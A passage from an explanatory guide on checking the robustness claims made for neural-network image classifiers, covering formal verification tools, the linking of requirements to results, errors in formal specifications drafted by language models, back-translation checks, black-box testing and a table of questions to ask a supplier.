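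Even experts have trouble with runs that don't finish. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 16 experienced users of programs that verify security protocols. Nine said slow or endless runs were the hardest part of learning the tools, and eight said the tools hang without any output. Eight had no systematic way to check that their model matched the real protocol. When a proof failed without revealing an attack, 11 simplified the model to find the cause.

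The bolt engineer can do the same by lowering the perturbation size until proofs succeed. If the verifier proves the property at 0.01 but times out at 0.03, she has learned that the set-up works and that the larger size causes the timeout. But she must not report the proof at 0.01 as meeting a requirement of 0.03.

### Linking requirements to results

VNVSPEC, the framework by Arief and colleagues, addresses some of these mistakes. The user starts with a need, such as "the system shall not diagnose from poor images", refines it into a measurable condition, and links that condition to a test or proof.

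In one example, a network scores how blurred an image is, and the score must stay above 0.35 for every change of up to 8 steps out of 255. CROWN calculates a lower bound on the score for each image. If all the bounds are above 0.35, the program records a pass. If any is lower, it records "inconclusive", because the true score may still be high enough. A fail requires an actual image that violates the condition. Once someone has set up these rules, a colleague who has never heard of CROWN can interpret the result correctly.

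VNVSPEC also checks the wording of requirements. Arief and colleagues inserted four kinds of defect into each of 36 requirements:

| Inserted defect | Found |
|---|---|
| An escape clause, such as "where possible and as appropriate" | 36 of 36 |
| No criterion for acceptance | 36 of 36 |
| Vague words, such as "fast and user-friendly" | 17 of 36 |
| A second condition in the same requirement | 0 of 36 |

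The last defect could mislead the manufacturer. If a single requirement is that the classifier must reject blurred photographs and log every rejection, testing only the rejection may make the whole requirement look satisfied.

The framework adds little running time. Checking its own specification took about half a second, and the link to an existing test program added less than a millisecond per test. Arief and colleagues concede that their measurements don't show how much work it takes to write the requirements, because nobody outside the project took part. The framework also checks wording instead of meaning, so it can accept a precise requirement that is wrong, such as the reversed blur limit in one of its own examples.

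### Specifications drafted by language models

An engineer who can't write a formal property can ask a language model to translate her requirement. Many of the resulting mistakes are syntax or type errors, which take time to fix but are easy to notice because the verifier reports them. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined 354 functions for which verification failed and counted 1,652 errors, 23 percent of them in syntax or types.

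A wrong specification that the verifier can prove is much more dangerous. Suppose the manufacturer's network takes brightness values from 0 to 255, and the language model writes the budget of 0.03 into the query without rescaling it. The query then allows edits 255 times smaller than the supplier's. The verifier would probably prove the property for nearly all the photographs that the network labels correctly, and every proof would be valid. The engineer would see an excellent result and have no reason to check the query.

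Verifiers accept many specifications that do not match the requirements they are meant to express. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used 182 mismatched pairs of a requirement and a formal specification, all of which passed verification. In one, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification described removing the last, so a program that removed the wrong element satisfied the specification.

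Measured error rates depend heavily on the task and on what researchers count:

- Req2Spec, an earlier language-processing tool, formalised 222 car requirements at Bosch with 71 percent accuracy, according to *Working Document -- Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (2025).
- *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that its generated specifications matched the intended meaning in 97.4 percent of cases, on a benchmark of 189 programming problems. Seven errors got past a language model that acted as judge, and tests with random inputs caught two of those.
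- *Spec-Harness* (2026) tested whether specifications also reject wrong outputs. With one method, 68 percent of tasks passed the verifier, but only 44 percent had a specification that met at least three-quarters of these checks. With another, the figures were 94 and 2 percent. A further method had 255 programs "verified" that contained no specification at all.

These studies concern ordinary software, so the rates for neural-network queries could be higher or lower. The third shows why the success rate with a verifier is a poor measure of whether a supplier's specifications are right.

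A language model given access to the system may also copy the system's mistakes into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave GPT-5.5 and two other models the requirements and code for 1,403 small programs, 903 of them faulty, without indicating which were faulty. A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but some passed because the specification was too weak or described what the code did. More elaborate prompts did not fully solve the problem. The bolt engineer should therefore have the language model draft the property from the requirement alone, without access to the network's answers.

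One remedy is to translate the formal specification back into English. In Amster and colleagues' tool, one language model writes the translation without seeing the original requirement, and a second compares the translation with that requirement. For the bolt query, the first model might write that no brightness value changes by more than 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 255, which an engineer could recognise as almost no change.

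Amster and colleagues scored each judge by averaging the shares of right and wrong specifications that it classified correctly. A language model given both texts at once scored between 79.6 and 84.0 percent, depending on the formal language. Back-translation raised this to between 87.9 and 93.1 percent, although it helped little with the strongest judge they tested. For programs in the language Dafny, back-translation caught 94.5 percent of the 182 wrong specifications and missed about 10.

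The engineer can add a check that needs no language model. She takes an edit she knows a supplier could make, such as darkening one pixel by 0.03, and tests whether the altered photograph lies within the query's input limits. If the query uses the wrong scale, the photograph falls outside them, and she finds the mistake before running the verifier.

### When the buyer can only send queries

Some suppliers keep the network on their own computers and let buyers submit photographs. A buyer can't run a verifier without the weights, but she can still test random samples and run attacks that use only the network's answers. SobolBox's sampling method, for instance, makes no assumptions about the network's design. A counterexample found through queries is as conclusive as any other, but failed attacks are much less useful as evidence of robustness if the weights later leak.

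Randomized smoothing can provide a guarantee without access to the network's weights, because it needs only the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input. This may be too expensive. If each photograph requires 100,000 copies and each query costs a tenth of a cent, one certificate costs 100 dollars. The buyer would also have to use the smoothed classifier day to day, and it may often be wrong if the supplier did not train the network on noisy images.

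A better arrangement is for an independent laboratory to receive the network in confidence and run the buyer's queries on it. The buyer then needs some assurance that the online service uses the same network. The laboratory can record the verified network's scores for 50 photographs, and the buyer can submit those photographs to the service every morning and compare the scores. A difference beyond rounding means something has changed. Matching scores are weaker evidence that nothing has, because an update could change the scores only for other photographs, and a dishonest supplier could recognise the 50 and treat them specially.

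### Questions for a supplier

| Question | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| Which harm does each property prevent? | The supplier can point only to accuracy or to a benchmark |
| Who wrote the properties, and who checked them? | A language model drafted them and the only check was that the verifier accepted them |
| What can the assumed attacker know and change? | The supplier chose the perturbation size after seeing which proofs succeeded |
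| How large is the allowed change in the file that a user submits? | Nobody can convert it from the network's units |
| How did you choose the test inputs? | The supplier picked them by hand or used them in training |
| How many inputs were proved, violated, unknown and timed out? | The report leaves out the undecided ones |
| Which verifier and settings did you use, and did a second tool agree? | The tool reports results from sampling as proofs |
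| Who attacked the system, with what access and how much effort? | Only the developers did, or the attack ignored the defence |
| Does the evidence cover the exact program we will use, including preprocessing? | The proof is for an earlier or more precise version |
| How much ordinary accuracy did the protection cost? | The supplier reports only results under attack |
| Who could add to the training data, and could the model reveal any of it? | The supplier can't say where the data or the starting model came from |
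| May we, or a laboratory we choose, test our own inputs and properties? | The supplier refuses both |
| What does the system do with inputs outside its operational domain? | It answers as usual and gives no warning |
| Who repeats the checks after an update, and will you tell us first? | The supplier may change the model without notice |
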